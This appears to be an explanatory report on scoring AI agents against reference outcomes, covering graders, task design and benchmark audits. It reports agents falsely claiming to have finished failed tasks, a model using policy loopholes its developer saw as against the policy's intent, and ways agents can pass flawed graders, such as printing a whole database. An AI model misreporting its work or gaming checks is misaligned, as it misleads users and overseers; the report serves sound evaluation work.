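# Measuring whether AI agents complete their tasks: success scoring against reference outcomes and scenario-based testing

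## What it means for an agent to complete a task

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain results and acts on its environment, for example by creating files, using the web or handing work to other agents. Most current agents combine a large language model with software called the agent harness, which passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. A test measures the two together, so the score applies to that combination of model and harness.

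A tester can mark a model's answers to a multiple-choice exam by comparing them with a key. An agent, however, has to change something, for example by booking a flight or repairing a program. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines success in an agent test as completing a task from end to end, which the tester establishes by comparing the final outcome with a correct one.

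### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary here follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2026. One of its examples is an agent that books flights.

A *task* is one test case: an instruction, a starting state and a rule for success. For the booking agent, the instruction might name a passenger and a flight. The starting state would be an airline database with a free seat on that flight and no reservation for the passenger. The rule would require the reservation to exist at the end. A *trial* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Language models produce different output from run to run, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The *trajectory* is the full record of a trial's messages, tool calls and tool results, also called a transcript or a trace.

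The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, along with any answer the agent has given. Anthropic's definition covers only the state, but this report includes the answer because some tasks, such as looking up a fare, don't change the environment. The *reference outcome* is what the test's author decides in advance is correct: a single outcome, a set of acceptable ones, or a condition that the outcome must meet. A *grader*, which can be a program, a language model or a person, checks the trial against the success rule. Under *binary success*, a trial scores 1 if it meets the whole rule and 0 otherwise.

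### The outcome and the agent's own claim

At the end of a trial, the booking agent may write that it has booked the flight. That statement is part of the trajectory. The outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, and there may be none even if the agent reports a booking.

Agents sometimes claim to have completed tasks that they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, or 36%, the agent's last message said it had completed the task. In a typical case, an airline agent announces a refund of $686, but the database has no record of one. Counting these 616 runs as successes would raise the measured success rate to about 89%, compared with about 82% based on the database.

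The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was just under half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani treats the link between independent checking and the lower rate as a hypothesis, since only one of the three domains worked this way. The counts are approximate because Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200 and left a fifth of all failures unclassified.

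Robot control shows a similar pattern. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had three agents attempt 75 manipulation trials each and asked them to declare success or failure when they stopped. Each agent claimed success in between 15% and 34% of its failed attempts. The agents were much better at recognising real success, which the strongest agent reported correctly in 54 of 55 cases.

An agent can also complete a task without reporting that it has finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a simulated physical world, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state in 399 episodes but never reported finishing in 201 of them. Mostly it kept issuing navigation commands. Whether that counts as failure depends on the success rule. The rule should require a report if someone is waiting to hear that the work is finished, because reporting is then part of the task. If only the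 goal state matters, a grader that requires a report will fail agents that did the job.

### Success as a function

Write *s* for the state of the environment at the end of a trial and *a* for the answer the agent gave. Binary success is then a function of the two:

S(s, a) = 1 if s and a together match the reference outcome, and 0 otherwise.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, splits this function into two factors, r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. If either factor is 0, the trial fails.

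In one of their retail tasks, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. The trial scores 1 if the agent's only change to the database is the return of that bottle, refunded to the right card, and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear in its messages. The agent's lookups and the rest of its wording don't affect the score.

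Tests of web-browsing agents use the same idea in slightly different notation. The reward function in *WebArena* (2023) takes all the actions and intermediate states of a trial as input. If the instruction is to place an order, the function checks that the order exists. *VisualWebArena* (2024), which adds tasks with images, likewise returns 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. If a task has several graders, binary success requires the agent to pass all of them. The alternative is partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for the parts of the task that the agent completed.

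The *success rate* is the average of these zeros and ones. If a test has N tasks, and the agent succeeds in cᵢ of its nᵢ trials at task i, then

success rate = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ).

Suppose an agent passes one task in all four trials and another in one trial out of four. Its success rate is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%. An agent that passes five trials out of eight on each task gets the same figure, although it is not reliable on either. The measure pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, distinguishes the two agents. The success rate goes by several names, and the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics lists the same calculation, goals achieved over total goals, as *Agent Goal Accuracy*.

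### Reaching the goal, following the rules, working efficiently

A success rate measures only how often an agent reaches the goal. It doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way or did the work at a reasonable cost, though people often assume it does. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured these separately for three models on τ-bench. Their results for the retail tasks include the following.

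| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Share of trials in which the agent's actions complied with policy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Average duration of a task, in seconds | 123.6 | 29.4 | 29.3 |

Mistral-Large-3 reaches the goal more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking but also breaks policy far more often. GPT-5 reaches the goal most often and breaks policy least often, but takes about four times as long as either. A buyer who cares about refunds going only to eligible customers would rank these models differently from one who cares about waiting times.

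Rules and goals overlap. In τ-bench, the reference outcome already takes company policy into account, so an agent fails the trial if it breaks policy in a way that alters the final database. For example, an agent that changes a basic economy ticket when policy forbids it scores 0. But policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a return. An agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks, so it still scores 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful trial.

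It is harder to say how many violations a test of the final database misses. Cao and colleagues recounted the successes, keeping only trials that also passed six further checks: four on policy and truthful statements, and two on whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one check. This standard is strict, since a trivial slip disqualifies a trial just as a forbidden refund does. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, which is a reason to be careful about its lead. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them, so there were few false alarms there, but this review could not find violations that the judge had missed. Even if the true failure rates are well below the reported ones,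 a test that looks only at the final database will credit many trials that a company would not want repeated. In such cases, the definition of success has to include following the rules.

Efficiency is easier to report separately, because turns, tokens, time and money can each have their own column. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score. It notes that one harness may score higher by using long trajectories and repeated retries, while another scores nearly as well at much lower cost.

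Developers sometimes combine the questions deliberately when they train an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that is looking for a cheap flight and earns 0.3 for reaching an intermediate page but loses 0.01 for every action. Such a signal helps a model learn but makes a poor test score, because a reader cannot tell whether a low number means a missed goal or a slow route.

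### An older idea from spoken dialogue

Researchers who built telephone systems for train timetables faced these problems in the 1990s. One common method compared each system reply with a key of acceptable answers, which tied the key to one way of conducting the conversation. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* to separate what a dialogue achieves from how it achieves it.

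"PARADISE: A Framework for Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents" represents a task as a table of attributes and values. For a caller who needs an evening train from Torino to Milano, the reference table, called a scenario key, lists Torino as the departure city, Milano as the arrival city, evening as the departure range and 8 p.m. as the departure time. One of the paper's two example dialogues confirms every detail and takes 23 utterances, while the other takes 10. Both convey the same four values, so they match the key and count as equally successful.

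PARADISE did not use binary success. An all-or-nothing measure, transaction success, was already in use. Walker and colleagues preferred the kappa coefficient, computed over a whole set of dialogues:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the proportion of values that agree with the keys and P(E) the proportion that would agree by chance. With made-up data for two systems, they took P(E) as 0.079. A system with 79.5% agreement then gets a kappa of 0.777, and one with 59% gets 0.555. The correction for chance allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty, and a dialogue that gets three values out of four still earns something.

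PARADISE's overall performance score added weighted success and subtracted weighted penalties for inefficiency, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The weights were estimated from users' satisfaction ratings. In the worked example, the less successful system scored higher overall because it wasted less of the caller's time, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review published 24 years later, describes the framework as a widely used baseline. Current agent tests keep the reference table but have mostly dropped the single blended score, and they compare different data. The PARADISE table records information exchanged between caller and system, whereas τ-bench inspects the database that the agent has altered.

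### When a correct outcome exists, and when it does not

When the correct outcome is known in advance, the hard part is writing the task carefully enough that only the intended outcomes are correct. A program can then compare states quickly for any number of trials, and it gives the same final state the same verdict every time. Yao and colleagues describe annotation under this approach as slow, but evaluation as fast and free of subjective human judgement. Anthropic lists the same advantages for graders written in code, and says their main weakness is that they can reject a valid result in a form the developer did not expect.

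Many useful tasks have no reference outcome to score against. Experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and the facts it should contain change as its sources change. A market scan and a due-diligence report for an acquisition also need different standards of completeness. Similarly, it takes judgement to decide whether a support agent struck the right tone with an angry customer, even when the refund is easy to verify. Many jobs have some parts that a program can check and others that need judgement. For example, a report may contain a revenue figure that a program can verify, but someone still has to judge the argument built around it.

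*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading tends to make evaluators measure what a machine can score at the expense of what they wanted to know. For example, a team might test its support agent only on refunds because refunds leave a record that a machine can check. The guide recommends treating automation as an explicit design decision and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

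### The steps of building a test

The work falls into eight steps, though a builder will usually return to the early ones after reading the first trajectories.

1. Write the task and fix its reference outcome.
2. Write a program that checks the final state and the answer.
3. Where a program cannot decide, have a language model judge whether the agent reached the goal.
4. For a long task, set checkpoints and decide how much credit each one earns.
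5. Run several trials of every task and report the success rate.
6. Build the simulated environment and, if the agent serves a person, the simulated user.
7. Run scenarios during development as integration tests, which exercise the model, its tools and the surrounding software together.
8. Check the test itself, by finding out whether trials that pass really succeeded and trials that fail really failed.

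## Writing a task and fixing its reference outcome

A task writer must decide what to tell the agent, what to leave for it to find out, and which final states to count as correct. The τ-bench task about the returned water bottle is a convenient example because its whole record fits on half a page.

### One task record

The record has two parts, and the agent sees neither. The first is an instruction for the simulated customer, a language model playing a shopper called Mei Davis. It gives Davis's postcode, which the agent needs to confirm the customer's identity, and tells Davis to ask for a return and an exchange together. It also describes Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief", which changes the conversation but not the correct outcome.

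The second part is the answer key. It contains one call to a tool that writes to the database, `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card to be refunded. It also lists the two required figures: 54.04, the price of the bottle and so the saving from returning it, and 41.64, the saving from the exchange.

The agent works from a policy document and a set of tools. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. This limit isn't in Davis's instruction, so the agent has to notice it, work out both savings, report them and carry out the return, which saves more.

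Yao and colleagues record the correct write call instead of writing out the finished database by hand. The tools are deterministic, so running that call on the starting database always produces the same finished database. Recording calls also makes annotation easier, because a task author can copy the actions from an agent's trial and correct them.

### Leaving only one possible outcome

The τ-bench grader accepts one final database per task. If the customer could reasonably answer a question in two ways, one of the answers leads to a different database, and the agent fails even though it did nothing wrong. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the instruction doesn't name a payment method, so the simulated customer may choose a different one from trial to trial.

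Davis's instruction doesn't name a payment method. The retail policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so the outcome is unique only if Davis's account leaves one permitted choice. A task author therefore has to check the account data and the policy as well as the instruction's wording.

A harder case is a customer whose request depends on what the agent says. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a retail customer named Ivan Hernandez asks when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the agent can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If that is impossible too, he wants to cancel nothing. The instruction gives a reply for each point where policy might block the request. It also lists what he doesn't know, including the shipping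 status and his own email address, so that the model playing him is less likely to invent an answer.

Task writers rarely foresee every such ambiguity, so Yao and colleagues used trial runs to find them. They drafted each instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the trajectory and revised the instruction, repeating this until they were confident that no ambiguity remained. They then ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero.

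They later examined 40 failed trials by a GPT-4o agent and found that four still came from a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction, which they then fixed. They also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one agent may have biased the tasks. Checking tasks with low success rates will find references that are too strict, but it is unlikely to find ones that are too lenient, because agents easily pass tasks with lenient references.

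### Three forms of reference outcome

Every reference outcome defines a set of acceptable final states, and a trial succeeds if it ends in one of them. Task authors can specify a single state, list several, or write a condition that the final state must satisfy.

**One exact state.** τ-bench uses this form for the database. If s* is the reference state and s the state at the end of the trial, then

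S(s) = 1 if s = s*, and 0 otherwise.

This form suits tasks in which the rules and the customer's wishes together settle every detail the grader compares. It also catches side effects, because any unwanted change to the database makes the states differ. But it requires the careful drafting described above, because the grader will always reject a correct outcome that the author overlooked.

**A set of acceptable states.** Shopping tasks often have a few correct outcomes. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, test agents that use websites on behalf of a person wearing a camera. In one task, the wearer is preparing a snack and asks the agent to order the tortillas they are using, and later a spread as well. More than one product listing, or more than one combination of packages, may satisfy such a request. If R stands for the requirements,

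G = {x : x satisfies R},

where x ranges over the states that the website can reach. Success is then

S(s) = 1 if N(s) = N(g) for at least one g in G, and 0 otherwise.

The normalisation function N removes differences that don't matter. It keeps the selected items, their quantities and any other required fields, but ignores the order in which the site displays them. It also converts equivalent packages to the units in the request, so two packs of six could match one pack of twelve if the author had registered them as equivalent. Extra items remain after normalisation, so a cart with the right tortillas and spread plus a jar of salsa fails.

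The list of accepted answers is useful only if it is complete. Chen and colleagues had an independent coding agent record its own solution before seeing the proposed answers, then check whether those answers covered the reasonable alternatives. People settled the remaining questions of meaning. Two reviewers later examined a sample of 40 tasks, and both accepted 36 of them (90%). For the other four, at least one reviewer objected to the answers or questioned whether the recording supported the request.

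A complete list of acceptable outcomes can also make a task too easy. In this test the agent is supposed to identify the product from the video, but one product might be acceptable under every plausible reading of the written request. If the agent can identify that product without the video, it can pass without using the video at all. Chen and colleagues keep such an answer in the list because it is correct, but they change the request or choose another recording.

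The acceptable set can change during a trial, as when the wearer adds the spread. Chen and colleagues verify the sets before and after the change but score only against the final one. An agent that chose the wrong tortillas and later replaced them therefore scores the same as one that waited before choosing.

**A condition.** A list becomes impractical when an agent can combine many choices or, as in programming, write a correct solution in countless ways. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, give each of their 24 tasks its own checking function:

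S(s, a) = check(θ, s, a), which is either 0 or 1,

where θ is the final version of the task's specification, s the final state and a the answer or document that the agent submitted.

In one of their tasks, a traveller needs a train and a hotel for a conference. A timetable change has also left only four minutes for a connection on the return ticket. To pass, the agent must send an itinerary and leave exactly one outbound ticket, one return ticket and one hotel stay in the booking system, such that

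- the outbound train runs on the right date and arrives before 13:00;
- the return train leaves after 17:30 and arrives before 23:00;
- every change of trains allows at least 12 minutes;
- the hotel is within 1.5 km of the venue, includes breakfast and covers the right nights;
- new spending is no more than 290.00.

Three outbound journeys fit the budget when combined with one of the hotels, and two trains are valid for the return. The scorer accepts any valid combination. A condition can also require the best available outcome. In a purchasing task from the same test, the agent must find the cheapest compatible monitor, stand and docking station, so the scorer checks every combination and accepts any with the lowest price.

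A condition accepts anything its author forgot to exclude. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote 147 negative controls, scripted wrong solutions that are each designed to fail one particular check. For the rail trip, one control leaves the broken return connection unrepaired, and another takes the first option in every list, which exceeds the budget. A third books a cheap first-class fare that the travel policy forbids. That trip meets every condition above and fails only a separate check on how the agent behaved. An author who reports a single score would have to add the fare class to the main condition.

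Four reviewers also wrote legitimate solutions that the scorer might wrongly reject, and they fixed every flaw they found. But each task exists in only one version, so any flaw they missed would affect the whole result for that kind of task.

### Generating tasks from small parts

Writing and checking tasks by hand is slow. Barres and colleagues wrote a program that assembles the telecom tasks in τ²-bench from small faults in a customer's phone service. In these tasks, the simulated customer has tools too and can change settings on a simulated phone when the agent suggests it.

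Each fault has three kinds of function. *Initialisation functions* create the problem, *solution functions* repair it using tools that the agent or the customer has, and *assertion functions* test whether the final state is correct. One published task combines two faults:

| | Airplane mode | SIM card |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | turn airplane mode on | unseat the card |
| Solution | switch airplane mode off | reseat the card |

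The assertion for the whole task is that the phone's service status is "connected".

Barres and colleagues put faults that exclude or replace one another into the same group. The generator picks at most one fault from each group and combines the functions of the chosen faults. It then checks that every assertion holds after initialisation and the full solution, which proves that the task is solvable, and that the task remains unsolved until all the solution functions have run. In the example, the phone still has no signal after the customer switches airplane mode off, and regains it only when they reseat the card. Without the second check, a task could count as a two-fault problem even if repairing one fault solved it.

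In the terms above, the reference outcome of a telecom task is a condition. Scoring uses only the assertions, so a repair that differs from the stored solution would also pass if it restores the service.

The generator produced 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of faults. Barres and colleagues sampled 114 of them, balanced by complaint (no service, faulty mobile data or failed picture messages) and by number of faults (two to nine). A task writer can partly control difficulty by changing the number of faults. In the original experiments, agents based on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini rarely solved tasks that needed more than seven actions. Newer models have done much better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% on the telecom tasks, with prompts adjusted to avoid known failures.

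The method works where a program can both create a fault and test whether it has been repaired, as with a simulated phone. It is less useful for a task like Davis's, where the difficulty lies in what a customer wants. The 2,285 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are all combinations of the same small set of faults.

### Rules for writing tasks

Anthropic proposes that a task is clear if two experts in the field, working independently, would agree on whether a trial passed. They should also be able to complete the task themselves. For the Davis task, that would mean giving two shop employees the policy, the account and the customer's requests, and seeing whether both return the bottle. If they disagree, the author should rewrite the task before running an agent on it.

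Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work on the command line, found a problem of this kind. An agent can write a correct script and still fail if the instruction doesn't say where to save it but the grader looks in only one place. In a customer-service test, the agent may have to gather the requirements from several places. Requiring Davis's two figures is fair because the customer asks for both savings, even though the agent's starting prompt doesn't mention them.

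Each task should come with an *oracle solution*, a stored solution known to work. Running it shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct result. In AGIBenchmark, the oracle solution may use only the tools available to the agent, and it must pass every check without a tool error. Zhu and colleagues also confirm that an agent fails if it finishes immediately. They don't penalise an agent for succeeding by a different route from the oracle solution.

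An oracle solution is particularly useful when no agent passes a task. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. A working solution shows that the task is possible and that the grader doesn't reject everything. It doesn't show that the instruction is clear, because the person who wrote the solution already knew what the grader checks for. Having someone solve the task before seeing the answer, as EgoUseBench does, is a better test of clarity.

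Finally, a test needs cases in which the agent should refuse or refrain from an action. When Anthropic built a test of web search for its Claude chatbot, it included questions that require a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the test had included only the first kind, a team could have raised its score by making the model search for everything. Some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to hand the customer to a human, and in an AGIBenchmark task about an insurance policy and a medicine leaflet, the correct answer may be that the documents don't contain the information.

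The reference outcome for a refusal task is often an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing. An agent that takes no action passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. A task author can make refusal tasks more informative by combining the forbidden request with a permitted one, so the agent has to decline one and carry out the other.

### An incomplete reference: the basic economy ticket

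A refusal task also works only if its writer has made sure that the policy allows no way to give the customer what they want. In the airline part of τ²-bench, some customers ask to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the reference outcome was a refusal. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 instead used two other rules, which let any passenger change cabin, even from basic economy, and let passengers in other cabins change flights. It upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. The customer paid more but got the new flight, and the grader scored the trial as a failure.

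Anthropic calls this solution legitimate in its announcement, and it does comply with the policy as written. But in the model's system card, a longer technical document on its abilities and safety, Anthropic describes the upgrade as a loophole that conflicts with the policy's apparent intent, along with a second manoeuvre in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. Legitimate solutions are hard to distinguish from loopholes even within this family of tests. In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues illustrate good conduct with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and offers to cancel and rebook instead.

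The task was at fault in either case, because the policy permitted an outcome that the reference excluded. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and ran three of its models on both the original and corrected versions.

| | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 appear equally good on the original tasks but are about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 also disappears. The corrections also fixed several other errors in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference. Anthropic, which has an interest in the higher figures, advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

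How an author should repair a task like this depends on what the airline wants. If it wants to prevent every change to a basic economy booking, the author should write that into the policy. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy ruled out any path to a modification. If the airline is willing to sell the upgrade, the author has to include the upgraded booking in the reference outcome. The author then also needs to specify in the customer's hidden instruction whether the customer would pay for the upgrade. Otherwise, the correct outcome will again depend on how the simulated customer replies.

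## Checking the result by program

A program can grade a trial by checking the agent's answer, the final state of the environment, the behaviour of any code the agent wrote, or the list of tool calls it made. Each method is prone to different errors, and many tests combine several methods.

### Matching the answer

Whole-string matching compares the agent's answer with a reference string, character by character. It suits short answers in a fixed form, such as an order number. If the reference is "8 p.m.", the grader rejects both "20:00" and "The train leaves at 8 p.m." Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore tell test writers to allow for equivalent expressions and redundant words. Test writers can also specify the format in the instruction, so that an agent that ignores it has failed the task.

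*Normalisation* removes differences of form before the comparison. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, give agents 145 tasks that use live Korean government data. For a text answer, their grader extracts whatever follows a fixed marker, strips out spaces and special characters, and compares the rest with every accepted value. The same treatment would ruin a number, because 1.5 would become 15. For numbers, the grader instead removes the commas, works out any arithmetic expression and accepts a result that is approximately equal to the reference:

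accept x if |x − x*| ≤ ε,

where x* is the reference value and ε the tolerance. One of their tasks asks by what percentage a share price of 1,680 differs from a bond's floor price of 532. The answer is 100 × (1680 − 532) / 532, or 215.789… With a tolerance of 0.01, the grader would accept 215.79 and narrowly reject 215.8. The author should set the tolerance to match the precision that the instruction asks for.

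A tolerance that is too tight can distort the results of a whole test. In CORE-Bench, a grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after the company fixed this and several other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness. A tolerance that is too loose can let wrong answers pass. At 1%, a grader would accept a refund of $680 when the airline owes $686.

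Substring matching checks whether the reference text appears anywhere in what the agent wrote. It suits conversation, where an agent can phrase a correct answer in many ways. But it can also accept wrong answers. "Your refund will not be 54.04" contains the reference "54.04", and "2012" contains the reference "12". An agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench use text copied from the database as the reference, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. Benchmark designers can prevent much of this by having the agent submit its final answer in a separate field and by rejecting answers that contain several candidates.

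Kim and colleagues use a language-model judge to check any answer that their program can't match. This recovers correct answers given in an unexpected form, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that the program has already accepted, so the program's rule still has to be strict.

None of these techniques helps if the reference is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The grader searched for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled reservations, and failed the trial even though the database and all five expected tool calls were correct. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys.

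### Comparing the final state

τ-bench compares the database the agent left behind with the one that the reference calls produce. Programs often make such comparisons using *hashes*. A hash is a short string computed from the data, and identical data always gives the same one, while even a small change almost certainly gives a different one. Kim and colleagues compare hashes too, and start a new server for every task so that nothing left over from an earlier trial affects the result. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which tests agents that build on-screen forms for customers, likewise scores a session 1 only if it ends in exactly the reference database state.

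State comparison covers every field, including those the author never thought about, so a trivial difference can fail a trial. A different timestamp, randomly generated booking number or wording of a note will change the hash, so the author has to hold such fields constant or leave them out of the comparison.

Vaghasiya and colleagues found this problem in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. They examined 50 of its multi-turn tasks. The official grader had marked 25 of them as failed, 20 because the states didn't match. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field irrelevant to the request, or the grader had compared a whole object when only a few of its fields mattered. A hash shows only that two states differ, so a developer also needs a list of the differing fields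 to tell these cases apart.

The method is weakest when the reference state is the same as the starting state. In another τ²-bench task from the same audit, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without trying to make the returns, and passed because the database hadn't changed.

### Scoring five trials of the Davis task

The τ-bench rule r = r_action × r_output combines state comparison with substring matching. In the Mei Davis task, the agent should return the water bottle, change nothing else and state the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Here is how the rule scores five invented trials of that task.

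| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both figures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but states only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and states both figures, but also makes an exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and states 41.64, but writes the other figure as "fifty-four dollars and four cents" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and states both figures, but never asks for the confirmation that policy requires | 1 | 1 | 1 |

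The agent that left out a figure and the one that made an extra exchange both correctly score zero. The agent that wrote a figure in words also scores zero, but this is a false failure because it gave Davis everything the customer wanted. This suggests that r = 1 isn't strictly necessary for success. It isn't sufficient either, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent that skipped the confirmation still passes.

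Three of these trials score 0, each for a different reason, but the product of the factors doesn't show which. A tester who stores r_action and r_output separately can see whether the agent changed the wrong record or left something out of its messages.

### Asserting conditions on part of the state

A grader can also check only chosen parts of the state, using assertions like those in the telecom tasks. If a task has m assertions g₁ to gₘ, each of which returns 1 or 0, then

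S(s) = g₁(s) × g₂(s) × … × gₘ(s).

The grader ignores everything that the assertions don't mention, which suits tasks with many correct final states.

An assertion can pass a failed attempt if it checks only for a sign of success. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, includes attacks in which the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this check inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

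Assertions can also break when what they refer to moves. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some graders locate a result by its position in a web page's code. Websites changed after the test's release, and 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser stopped working. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Checking the underlying record is safer where one exists. For an online purchase, a grader can look for the order in the shop's database, since a confirmation page can appear even when no order was recorded.

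Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own test, Tool-Veritas, around assertions. A language model judges matters such as message quality, but it can't overrule a failed assertion. Across 70 tasks and six models, the test's verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 401 of 420 trials, and all 19 disagreements were false failures. That is encouraging for a design meant to prevent unearned passes, although the same team designed both the tasks and the grader. The agreement rates aren't directly comparable with those from the team's audits of other tests, because the tasks and most of the models differ.

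### Running software tests

When the agent's job is to write code, the grader can run the code. SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, does this with the tests that human developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests involved:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix. They check whether the agent has solved the problem.
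- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the agent has broken something unrelated.

The agent sees the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. It succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. If it changes nothing, the FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail. If it removes an error by deleting a feature that other code depends on, some PASS_TO_PASS tests should fail.

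Running the code lets the grader accept solutions that look nothing like the developers' own, but only if they pass the tests. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a deprecation warning with particular wording. The report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers chose the wording in a discussion that the agent can't read. An agent that makes the setting work therefore fails, even though that is a reasonable response to the report.

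Tests can also be too easy to pass. A common way to broaden them is *fuzz testing*, in which a program generates many inputs and compares the agent's code with a reference implementation on each one. This works only if the inputs can reveal mistakes. For example, the function relu returns 0 for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers can't distinguish it from a function that always returns 0. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues calculate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Audits of SWE-bench have found both tests that reject good solutions and tests that accept bad ones.

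Tests that run a complete application can give different results for the same code, for instance because a page loads slowly. Running the oracle solution several times shows whether a test has this problem before it affects any agent's score.

### Catching unwanted side effects

The PASS_TO_PASS tests guard against side effects in code. Evaluations of agents that work on databases and files need a similar check. An agent might restore a customer's phone signal but also switch the customer to a more expensive plan, and a test that only asserts that the service is connected would pass that trial.

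Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend that the grader examine irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, for example the files that should have stayed the same. One way to do this is to save the state before and after the trial and list the differences. Write D for the changes the agent made, R for the changes the task requires and A for all the changes the author is willing to allow. The trial passes if

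R ⊆ D ⊆ A,

which means that the agent made every required change and none outside the allowed set. Exact state comparison is the special case in which A equals R. Assertions alone amount to letting A include everything they don't test. Most tasks call for something in between. The author of a refund task might require the refund, allow a note on the customer's file and forbid everything else.

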